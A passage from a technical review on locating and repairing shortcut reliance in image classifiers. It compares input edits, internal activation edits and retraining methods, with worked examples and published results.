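| Repair | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 77.0 | 45.8 | 49.6 |
| Input removal | 84.6 | 86.8 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Reset at depth 0.10 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
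| Reset at depth 0.25 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| Reset at depth 0.50 | 90.3 | 91.8 | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| Reset at depth 0.67 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| Reset at depth 0.83 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| Reset at depth 0.92 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 61.7 | 64.8 |

In all four columns, accuracy was highest at a depth of 0.50 and lowest at 0.92, where the reset did slightly worse than input removal. Accuracy was fairly stable between 0.25 and 0.67, so someone who can't measure withdrawability for each image would lose little accuracy by choosing a layer near the middle.

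When Wang and Lu tried the trained reset at every layer, the best layer for an image came before the loss of local control in 83% to 91% of cases. This is clearly better than chance but less striking than it first appears, because the loss typically occurs about 60% of the way through the network, so a randomly chosen layer would come before it roughly 60% of the time.

The reset still raised accuracy by 7 to 16 points at a depth of 0.92, although local control was usually lost well before that depth. Local control lasts until late for some images, which may explain part of the gain. The second network could also learn to write evidence for the right class into the space it fills, in addition to removing the cue, because its training rewards correct labels.

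### Why the internal edit beat the input edit

The advantage of the reset is consistent with the proof about whole-state replacement. The proof shows only that an internal edit can match a given input edit, so a different internal edit may do better, especially when the input edit is poor.

Training is one likely reason for the advantage. The reset learned from thousands of pairs how this classifier responds when the cue is absent, while the edited pictures were given to the classifier without any such adjustment. A fairer comparison would be with a network that repaints the picture and is trained on the same pairs with the same rewards.

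Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because some simpler internal edits that didn't learn to reproduce the reference activations also beat input removal. Averaged over the two datasets, worst-group accuracy was about 75% for input removal, 78.8% for setting the activations at the cue's position to zero, and 82.6% for applying LEACE there. However, Wang and Lu chose the layer for each of these two edits using validation images, and input removal had no comparable tuning.

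Input removal also did badly on images where the cue matched the label. Wang and Lu attribute this to removing the cue before the network has extracted useful context from the scene. Part of the drop occurs because the network loses a cue that helped it predict the label. The reset avoided most of the drop, partly because it left some images unedited. When it had to edit every image, its accuracy on matching images fell from 96.9% to 95.3%, averaged over both datasets.

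Another possible reason is the quality of the edited pictures. Input removal requires an edited image at test time, according to the appendix, and uses the same editing operation as the reference images, according to the main text. But the two kinds of image can't be identical. Wang and Lu measured how far the classifier's probabilities after each repair were from its probabilities for the reference image, as a share of the original distance. For input removal, this score would be 0 if the images were identical, but it was 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Wang and Lu don't state what input removal puts in the cue's place.

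The edit probably doesn't replace each background with one of the opposite type, which is what the Waterbirds reference images have. That swap would make every matching image misleading and every misleading image matching, so the groups would exchange accuracies and worst-group accuracy would stay near 75.8%.

The reference images also make the Waterbirds result harder to interpret. The "cue-removed" reference for a land bird on water shows the bird on a land background, which is itself a cue for the right answer. A reset that learned to reproduce such references could raise worst-group accuracy by supplying a helpful background, without making the classifier any less reliant on backgrounds. Removing the reward for correct labels lowered worst-group accuracy only from 85.6% to 84.9%, averaged over both datasets, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the references alone can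 teach the reset to supply helpful backgrounds.

The second objects in UrbanCars provide cleaner evidence, because their reference images contain no replacement cue. For this cue alone, Evidence Reset reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% in the ResNet and 77.5% in the transformer, compared with 59.4% and 62.9% for input removal. So the internal edit was about 15 points better even with sound reference images, although it still had the advantages of training and a choice of layer.

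### Which layers learn the shortcut

The replacement experiments examine a network after training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, instead measure how much each part of a network contributes to the harm a shortcut does during training. For one cue, which is close to a real watermark, they blended a small handwritten digit into the upper left corner of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In the version described here, the digit is strongly visible and almost always matches the label.

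They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies side by side. One copy learned from clean data, in which the cue did not predict the label. The other shared some of its blocks with the clean copy, while its remaining blocks learned from the skewed data. By changing which blocks were shared and testing on clean data, the researchers could measure two effects:

- Encoding is the share of the harm that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data.
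- Forgetting is the share of the harm that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data.

A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after training with the digits, so the harm was 21 points. When the first four blocks came from clean training, the error rate was about 7.5%, and about 85% of the harm disappeared even though the last two blocks had learned from skewed data. In the reverse arrangement, only the last block was trained on clean data, which left about 24% of the harm and an error rate of about 9.4%.

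The next table shows the percentage of the encoding that each block added in ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. The last column shows how much of the forgetting came from block 6, the final linear layer.

| Cue and network | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Forgetting in block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 80.6 |
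| Digit, ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 76.1 |
| Bird background, DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| Bird background, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 | 67.0 |
| Gender for hair colour, DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 | 84.7 |
| Gender for hair colour, ResNet-18 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget the features needed for the task. This description fits the digit cue best. For gender, a more abstract cue, most of the encoding came from the fifth block. Pretraining also affected where encoding occurred. When DeiT-Ti learned the digit task from scratch, its first block contributed 23.7% of the encoding, compared with 1.1% after pretraining.

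Most of the "forgetting" came from the final linear layer. Retraining that layer alone on clean data removed most of the harm, so the earlier layers must still have supplied much of the information needed for the task. The problem was largely in how the final layer weighted that information. An edit that only removes the digit leaves those weights unchanged, so it may restore less accuracy than retraining the final layer.

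No single block was responsible for the shortcut. When Tsoy and Konstantinov took one block at a time from clean training and trained the other five on the digits, the harm prevented by the six blocks of DeiT-Ti added up to about 151% of the total harm. The blocks' contributions therefore overlap, and adding them up does not show where the shortcut is.

### Three measurements, three kinds of depth

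In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) followed visual patterns through a network that had learned a shortcut. They used an automatic method to find recurring local patterns in the activations and checked at each layer whether they could still identify them. The patterns remained traceable through most of the network and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools its activations over all positions. Weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on the shortcut.

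This is consistent with local control disappearing around 60% of the way through the network. A pattern can remain visible at its original position after the later layers no longer use it there, because finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

Suppose a vision transformer relies on a watermark in the corner of a picture. The corner patch tokens may represent the watermark clearly until the last block, which Gröbner and colleagues would detect. But the class token may have copied the information by the seventh block. Replacing the corner tokens at the ninth block would then change almost nothing, so the withdrawability there would be close to 0. During training, the second and third blocks may have learned to represent the watermark and the final layer to rely on it, which Tsoy and Konstantinov would measure.

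Withdrawability is the most directly useful of the three for choosing where to make a local edit, because it tests the edit itself. At a layer where the watermark is easy to see, a local edit may already be too late. The blocks that learned the watermark are not necessarily the best place to edit either, since the reset on backgrounds and objects worked better in the middle of the network than near the input.

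## What a gap between the two recoveries shows

A recovery gap is an average, so very different sets of images can produce the same gap. In the earlier worked example, the mark had lowered accuracy by 40 points, and the input edit restored 20 points more than the internal edit, so the recovery gap was 20/40, or 0.50. Of the 500 images, the classifier got 300 right under both edits, 110 only under the input edit, 10 only under the internal edit and 80 under neither. These four outcomes have different explanations, so it helps to sort the images by outcome before explaining the gap. Images that the classifier gets right despite the mark should be left out, because neither edit has anything to restore there.

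### A mark that activates two features

Suppose a positive score means the classifier gives the wrong answer. The task evidence contributes −2, so the answer is right on the clean image. The mark activates two features that add 2.5 each, which raises the score to 3. Erasing the mark from the image or switching off both features returns the score to −2. Switching off only one feature lowers the score to 0.5, which reverses half of the mark's effect but leaves the answer wrong. Someone who measured only accuracy would therefore conclude that the feature was irrelevant.

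Now suppose a later layer adds 5 whenever at least one of the two features is active. Switching off only one then leaves the score unchanged. If the later layer adds 5 only when both are active, switching off either one fully corrects the answer.

Inserting a feature into the clean image helps tell these networks apart. The experimenter sets the feature to its level in the marked image and leaves everything else unchanged.

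| How the two features combine | Remove one | Remove both | Insert one | Insert both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Either one adds the full 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Only both together add 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 3 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements ADDER, OR and AND gates. They prove that removing components one at a time and inserting them one at a time can each find every input to an ADDER gate, but of the two, only removal can do so for an AND gate and only insertion for an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a practical example, a tiny transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate. Two of the three search methods tested found only one of the heads, and the third found neither.

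Real networks differ in how much they spread an effect over several components. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about pictures that contradict what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads favoured the answer from training. Switching them all off changed many answers, but 85.5% of those changes required switching off more than one head. Each head tested alone still lowered the lead of the answer from training by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, much as in the ADDER network. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the changes required switching off more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

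### When both edits work

If both edits correct an image's classification, the internal edit may have removed exactly what the mark added. But a very large internal edit, like the one that hides a word inside CLIP, would succeed however the network encodes the mark. A disruptive edit can also succeed by luck. For example, if a skin classifier tends to output "benign" whenever its activations are disturbed, any disturbance will correct its classification of harmless moles that a mark made look malignant. Trying random edits of the same size would reveal this, as would testing the internal edit on melanomas that a mark made look benign.

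A small edit that works is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the mark's trace is only in the edited place. In the AND network, removing either feature corrects the answer, so two experimenters could each find a different feature and believe it is where the shortcut is stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in a language model helps with changing it. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and recorded how much of the probability returned. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model gave a chosen false answer.

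Editing a fact did not work best at the layers where restoring the activations helped most, although it should have if an edit has to act where the fact is stored. Across 652 facts in the model GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation results raised this only to 94.8%. This calls for some caution because the editing method ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the result was much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has gathered at others.

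The same thing can happen in the redundancy example. Subtracting 5 from the score at any point corrects the marked image, even at a layer that has nothing to do with the mark.

Wang and Veitch (2025) found an even clearer case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started with a method that makes a language model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method chooses the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and with its usual shift these heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did just as well. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits each worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

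Localisation did help in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). The researchers confirmed that editing the components with the largest effect on the output was often no better than updating the entire model. But when they edited only the layers that look up a fact about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, the edits held up better. They tested this by asking the question in multiple-choice form, and by retraining the model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the rest. Edits in many places can produce the desired answer to one prompt, but where the edit is made can still affect how well the change carries over to other prompts.

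Any of these edits could put new information into the model. Setting a feature to its value on the clean image can do little except undo the mark's effect, so when this works, it is better evidence of where the model represents the mark than a successful optimised edit is. Even then, the experimenter has to try other places in the model before concluding that this one is special.

### When only the input edit works

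This outcome has the most possible explanations, because an internal edit can go wrong in many ways.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The edit missed a feature or removed only part of it | Recovery rises as the experimenter removes more features |
| The features are redundant | Each one matters more once the others are off |
| The edit is at the wrong layer or position | Clean activations correct the answer elsewhere but not here |
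| The encoding is nonlinear | Clean activations work here, but removing every linear trace does not |
| Later layers compensate | Holding later components fixed makes the edit more effective |
| The ablation does damage | The same edit also harms images without the mark |
| The mark hides task evidence | A neutral patch of the same shape causes the same mistake |

### Removing features in growing groups

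To test for missed and redundant features, the experimenter first switches off the feature whose removal helps most on validation images, then measures the others again with that one still off, switches off the one that now helps most, and repeats. At each step, the control is to switch off a random group of the same number of equally active features. If recovery rises to the level of the input edit, the original edit to the representation was incomplete.

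Measuring again at each step is essential for redundant features. In the OR network, removing either feature has an effect of 0 while the other is on and 5 once the other is off. In the ADDER network, the effect is 2.5 in both cases. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this difference to find backup components. They remove a known set of components and rank the others by how much their effects grow.

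Their main example is GPT-2 small, a language model that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name, but switching them off lowers Mary's 2.57-logit lead over John by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Switching off all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The ranking distinguished the eight backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first switched off three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

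Models don't always have a backup for removed components. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the components that four language models used to represent whether something is alive, then searching for a replacement. The search found almost nothing, although it could have missed a more diffuse backup.

The growing-group procedure is hard to start if removing each feature on its own appears to have no effect, as in the OR network. Insertion avoids this problem because either feature has the full effect when inserted into a clean image. The inserted amount should be one that occurs in real marked images, because an unnaturally large amount could change the prediction for unrelated reasons.

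The initial list of candidates also matters. Vitry and colleagues report that the spurious directions a vision model uses may differ from the ones people have annotated. In language models, Guo and colleagues found that feature sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation with the output.

### Replacing activations with clean ones

Setting a feature to zero can remove more than the mark added to it. Suppose a feature has a value of 6 with the mark and 4 without it, because the object also activates the feature. The mark added 2, but zeroing the feature subtracts 6.

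Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe this problem for neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true. They pair each statement with a version of the opposite truth value and place every ablation on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the ablation gives the neuron, m is the midpoint of its values for the two statements, and Δ is its value for the paired statement minus its value for the original. The formula maps the original value to 1 and the paired value to −1. For the feature above, with the marked image as the original, m is 5 and Δ is −2, so zeroing gives 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5, far beyond the clean value at −1. Replacing a neuron's value with its average has a similar problem, because the same average can be a small change for one pair and an extreme change for another.

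With a planted mark, the experimenter can avoid the damage caused by zeroing features by setting each chosen feature to its value in the clean counterpart instead. If this works much better than zeroing, the zeroing was doing damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes another check, which makes a change of the same size in the same place but with altered signs, so that the change is unrelated to what the network computed there.

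The experimenter should next replace more than the chosen features. Suppose the input edit has a recovery of 0.80 and restoring the clean values of the chosen features has a recovery of 0.30. If replacing all the activations at the mark's position raises the second figure to 0.75, most of the missing effect is at that position, either in features that were not chosen or in a nonlinear code. If it stays near 0.30, the information has probably moved, and the experimenter should try earlier layers, where local control is stronger, or other positions, such as the class token.

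To distinguish missed features from a nonlinear code, the experimenter can use LEACE to remove everything a linear classifier can detect at the mark's position. If LEACE fails to restore the correct behaviour where clean activations succeed, and does little damage on unmarked images, a nonlinear code is the likelier explanation. The watermark that is light on dark photographs and dark on light ones would produce this result.

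### Why decoding the mark does not show use

The layer where a linear classifier detects the mark most easily may be the wrong one to edit, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third computes k. The output depends only on the unit for the full sum. A classifier could recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would never affect the output.

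Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a vision transformer they trained to count from one to ten. The input pictures contained black squares and rectangles that lined up exactly with the patches. At each layer, they trained linear classifiers to identify the count from a single token. They also copied tokens between pictures with different counts to see whether the network's answer changed.

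| Token | Layers | Count decodable | Copying the token changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle | Over 90% | No |
| Class token | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

The most surprising result is for object tokens in the middle layers. Huang and Chang took an object that was present in both pictures and copied its token from the picture with two objects into the picture with one. The network then answered "two", although the picture still contained one object and the classifier could barely identify the count from that token. They suggest that the class token is still collecting information from the object tokens at this depth, which would also explain why replacing the class token has no effect yet. By the final layers it has finished, so changing the object tokens no longer affects the answer. They checked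 20 pairs of pictures in one small network, so the exact layers may differ in other models.

Being able to detect a mark easily doesn't show that the classifier has a shortcut. *Representation Is Not Reliance* found that spurious patterns remained separable in a vision model trained without the bias that makes them useful.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that a network's activations and outputs on ordinary inputs don't always determine what an edit will do. Suppose the third coordinate of the activations, x₃, is 1 for every image in the dataset. A network with output F and one with output F + 4(x₃ − 1) then give identical answers on every image, but setting x₃ to 0 lowers the second network's output by 4 more than the first's. Gradients can reveal the difference because they are computed from the network itself, not only from its recorded behaviour.

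*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using such classifiers only to generate hypotheses, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes the same limitation in concept activation vectors. Decoding can still be a useful starting point. Guo, Syed and colleagues used a sharp rise in a classifier's accuracy to find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, and editing those layers worked well.

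### Compensation by later layers

Later components can partly cancel the effect of an ablation. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a later attention layer that contributes more after an earlier one is removed. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70%, which leaves the original component's effect smaller but usually still visible. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports a similar effect in a vision model.

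Researchers disagree about the cause. Gong and colleagues describe backups that are dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components oppose the main one all along, in proportion to its strength, so removing it also removes the opposition, and nothing new switches on. Of the 81 later components they tested in four language models, 52 opposed the main component in this way, while 16 reinforced it.

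Either kind of compensation can hide a feature that matters. Suppose the task evidence is −2, the mark's two features add 4 and 3, and a later component subtracts half of whatever the stronger feature adds. The score is −2 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 3. Removing the stronger feature also removes that subtraction, so the score becomes −2 + 3 = 1. It falls by only 2, although the feature was adding 4.

To test for this, the experimenter removes the feature again while holding the later component at its output from the unedited run. The score is then −2 + 3 − 2 = −1, which gives the right answer. Gong and colleagues did the equivalent in GPT-2 small, where holding the backup heads at their original outputs made removing the main heads much more damaging. This is only a test, because the held output still depends on the mark. Removing both of the mark's features is the better repair, since it brings the score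 to −2 without holding anything fixed.

### Marks that hide task evidence

A sticker on a skin lesion can mislead a classifier because the network may respond to the sticker and because it can't use the part of the lesion underneath. Suppose the clean score is −2, of which the covered part contributes −3 and everything else contributes 1. The sticker's features add 2, so the score with the sticker is 1 + 2 = 3. Removing all of the sticker's features from the activations lowers the score only to 1, which is still wrong. An input edit may do better if the fill resembles the hidden part of the lesion. This is most plausible for a thin mark such as a hair, where the skin on either side is a good guide.

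The experimenter can test this by covering the same part of the clean image with a neutral patch. A score of 1 would mean that hidden evidence accounts for 3 of the 5 points, so removing the sticker's trace could give a logit recovery of at most 0.40. The patch's colour or outline can also mislead the classifier, so the experimenter should try several fills.

The test with clean activations copies in activations from the clean image, which contain the evidence that the sticker covered. They can therefore correct the answer even if the original edit had already removed every trace of the sticker. Taking the replacement activations from the image with the neutral patch avoids this problem.

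### Crossing the two edits

A two-by-two design uses four versions of each run: no edit, the input edit alone, the internal edit alone, and both together. If the internal edit removes only the mark's trace, it should change nothing once the mark has been removed from the image. The table shows how four faults would affect the score in the redundancy example.

| Fault | No edit | Input edit | Internal edit | Both |
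|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internal edit misses one of the mark's features | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| The internal edit removes the mark's features and task evidence worth −2.5 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The input edit leaves half of the mark's effect | 3 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| The fill adds a new misleading cue worth 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |

In the top two rows, only the input edit works, and the internal edit leaves a score of 0.5 in both. Combining the edits distinguishes an incomplete internal edit, which does no harm after the input edit, from a damaging one, which spoils the correct answer. The remedy for an incomplete edit is to remove more features, which would probably make a damaging one worse.

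Real networks won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the effect of an edit can depend on the rest of the image. An internal edit might do more damage on a marked image than on one with the mark edited out. Where true clean images are available, the experimenter should apply the internal edit to those too, so that any remaining trace of the mark or poor fill can't affect the measurement of damage.

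Hufe and colleagues used this design in their experiment on written words in CLIP. Adding the internal edit to the blurring hardly helped, which suggests that the blurring had left little readable text.

### When only the internal edit works

The bottom two rows of the table show two reasons why the input edit might fail. It may have left part of the mark visible, or the fill itself may mislead the classifier. If adding the internal edit corrects the answer, part of the mark probably remains, and if the answer stays wrong, the fill is the more likely cause. The experimenter can test this by putting the same fill into unmarked images, where a harmless fill would not change the classifier's answers.

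A third possibility is that something else in the picture activates the same feature. Suppose a misleading word is on a note beside a bottle, and the bottle's label activates the same text features. Erasing the note lowers the score from 3 to 0.5, while switching off the text features lowers it to −2. An input edit that left a trace of the note could produce the same scores, and combining the edits gives −2 in both cases. But here the clean picture, which never had a note, also scores 0.5. The input edit therefore has a logit recovery of 1 even though the answer is still wrong, and the internal edit has a recovery of (3 + 2)/(3 − 0.5) = 2.

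Measuring the feature's activation on the edited and clean pictures distinguishes these explanations. If the feature is active on both, another cue is responsible. If it is active only on the edited picture, the edit left a trace or the fill created one.

If it is active on neither, the internal edit may be doing more than removing the mark. A trained edit, such as Wang and Lu's reset, can learn to add evidence for the right class. The experimenter can check for this by applying the edit to unmarked images of every class, at positions where a mark could have been. An edit that only removes the mark should leave the scores of these images almost unchanged.

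### When neither edit works

If the classifier is right on the clean counterpart, it has enough task evidence when the mark is absent, so either both edits must be faulty or the mark must hide something that the fill didn't restore. The tests above apply to each edit separately.

If the clean answer is wrong too, another shortcut may be misleading the classifier, or the classifier may never have learned the task. If it never did, the task evidence is close to 0. A mark that adds 5 to the score then brings it to about 5, and removing the mark perfectly leaves the score near 0, so the classifier is guessing. The recovery can still be 1, as it was for the network that learned only the zebras' watermark, so the experimenter should look at the accuracy itself.

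The experimenter can test whether the network has learned features for the task by keeping all the earlier layers fixed and training a new final layer on images in which the mark is equally common in every class. Wang and Lu report that, for the birds on misleading backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, compared with 85.7% for removing the background from the picture. Those networks had clearly learned useful features for birds. If accuracy stays low after retraining, the last fixed layer's activations probably contain little evidence about the task that a linear layer can use.

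A new final layer may succeed by using features that the old one barely used. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet may have features for feathers and beaks that contribute little to its bird classifier's output. The experimenter can test this by replacing a land bird with a water bird and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. If the score hardly moves, the classifier isn't using the bird, and removing the mark won't change that. The classifier needs a new final layer, or more training if the features are missing.

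## Choosing a repair and checking that it holds

If the classifier can recognise the object without the mark, the choice of repair depends mostly on how easy the mark is to find in the picture and whether the person making the repair can access the network's activations.

### Conditions for each repair

An input edit suits a mark that is visible, doesn't overlap the evidence for the task, and looks regular enough for a detector to find reliably. Typed text at the edge of an ultrasound scan is an example. The edit needs no access to the model, so it works for a classifier that a hospital can only use through a vendor's software. A person can also inspect the edited picture before the classifier processes it.

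An internal edit suits a mark that varies in place or form but affects the activations similarly each time, such as handwritten words in images given to CLIP. It also suits a change in brightness, which has no location to mask. It requires access to the activations and a way to change them while the network runs.

| Repair | Needed beforehand | Extra work per image | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
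| Input edit | A detector or masks, and a tested fill | Finding and filling the mark | A missed mark keeps its full effect, and a false alarm can erase evidence |
| Projection on every image | Marked and unmarked images of one class | Almost none | Every image changes, including unmarked ones |
| Projection only when the mark is detected | The same, plus a detector | Detection and sometimes a second run of the later layers | A missed mark keeps its full effect |
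| Sparse features off | An autoencoder and a way to choose features | One pass through the autoencoder | Other features may still carry the mark |
| Attention heads off | Pictures with and without the mark, or a label-free score | None | The network also loses legitimate uses of those heads |

The choice of repair also depends on how common the mark is. Suppose projecting out a direction raises accuracy by 40 points on marked images and lowers it by 5 on unmarked ones. Applying the projection to every image then improves overall accuracy only if more than one image in nine has the mark. If the mark is rarer, it is worth adding a detector that triggers the projection only when it finds the mark, although Bareeva and colleagues warn that the detector may fail to trigger the correction when it is needed. Overall accuracy is the wrong basis for the decision if some mistakes, such as missed melanomas,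 are much worse than others.

### When retraining is better

Neither edit is enough if the classifier never learned the task, if the mark's trace overlaps heavily with the task evidence, or if there are too many cues to remove one by one. In these cases, retraining can do more if someone has access to the weights and suitable data.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows when a new final layer is enough. One network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted marks: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time. The network was 99.2% accurate on ordinary test pictures and 0% accurate in the worst group. Alavi then made training pictures in which the marks varied at random. Retraining only the final layer on these pictures raised worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it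 to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

Alavi got a different result with a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on images of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Training a new final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 98.2%. Most of the problem was in the final layer, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments.

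One risk of retraining on edited pictures is that an edit may change the object but not the label. When Alavi varied only the backgrounds and let 5% of the edits swap in a bird of the other class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Checking a sample of edits helps, but the sample has to be large. Even if 50 edits contain no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%, which is above the tolerable rate of about 3% that Alavi's theory predicts for this experiment.

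### Five corrections with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under conditions common in medicine, where data are scarce and the mark almost always agrees with the label. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on nine datasets. Eight of these had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the rarest groups had eight training and two validation images each.

- P-ClArC projects out the mark's direction. Here the researchers also trained the layers after the projection.
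- RR-ClArC trains the network further, with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the new picture joins the training set with its original label.

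The table averages results over the nine datasets. Average group accuracy weights each combination of class and mark equally. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Correction | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | A few epochs |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | Often several hundred epochs |
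| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | At most 25 epochs |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | Over 200 epochs in some cases |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | Image generation, then up to 20 epochs |

CFKD was the most consistently effective method, with the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but it had the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. On one set of tumour images from two hospitals, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause, partly because only an expert can judge whether a generated tissue image is realistic.

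CFKD also had a very good teacher, a second network trained on balanced data. In practice a person would have to judge the generated pictures. With four for each original, that could mean about 4,000 judgements per dataset. The other four methods received the true group labels instead.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. On most datasets the network already classified all 32 it reused correctly, so almost no loss was left to learn from. DFR did much better on pictures of ovarian follicles, where it had 93 images per group and raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%.

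The group labels can be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by clustering heatmaps, a method called spectral relevance analysis. This worked well when the irrelevant cue was the brightness of a plain background, but it failed completely for gender in photographs of faces. In one set of tissue images, the clusters reflected whether a picture contained a black bar instead of the difference in colour between hospitals.

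### Why two validation images are too few

If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One more correct answer raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points, which can easily change which settings look best.

Suppose a bad repair classifies each minority image correctly 30% of the time. It will get both validation images right 9% of the time. If someone tries 20 such repairs and the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right. Similar settings tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance is probably lower, but trying more repairs still makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck.

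The shortage of minority images in the validation set affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most because they have many settings to tune. In one experiment on blond hair, validation accuracy was highest when the projection was placed after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it was placed after the sixth. With so few validation examples, a method with fewer settings can be the safer choice even if its best result is worse. Moving some minority images from the training set to the validation set would make the choice of settings more reliable, but it would leave fewer images for estimating the mark's direction.

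### Trying to bring the shortcut back

A corrected network may still contain the shortcut in a form that its final layer can use. Lu and Ji (2026) describe a way to check for this in *Association Restoration Test*. They freeze the corrected network and take its features, the activations just before the final layer. Within each class, they find the direction that separates images with different values of the irrelevant cue, such as land and water backgrounds. They first remove half of the component that separates the classes, so that the direction captures less of the task evidence.

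They discard a direction if it separates the two sets poorly or if either set has fewer than 20 images. They then strengthen each test image's own component along the direction for its true class:

h′ = h + β u uᵀ(h − μ)

Here h is the feature vector, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the class average. With β = 2, a component of 1 along u becomes 3. With β = −1, the formula would remove the component, much as P-ClArC does. The network's own final layer then classifies h′. If it makes more of the mistakes expected from relying on the shortcut, the shortcut was still usable.

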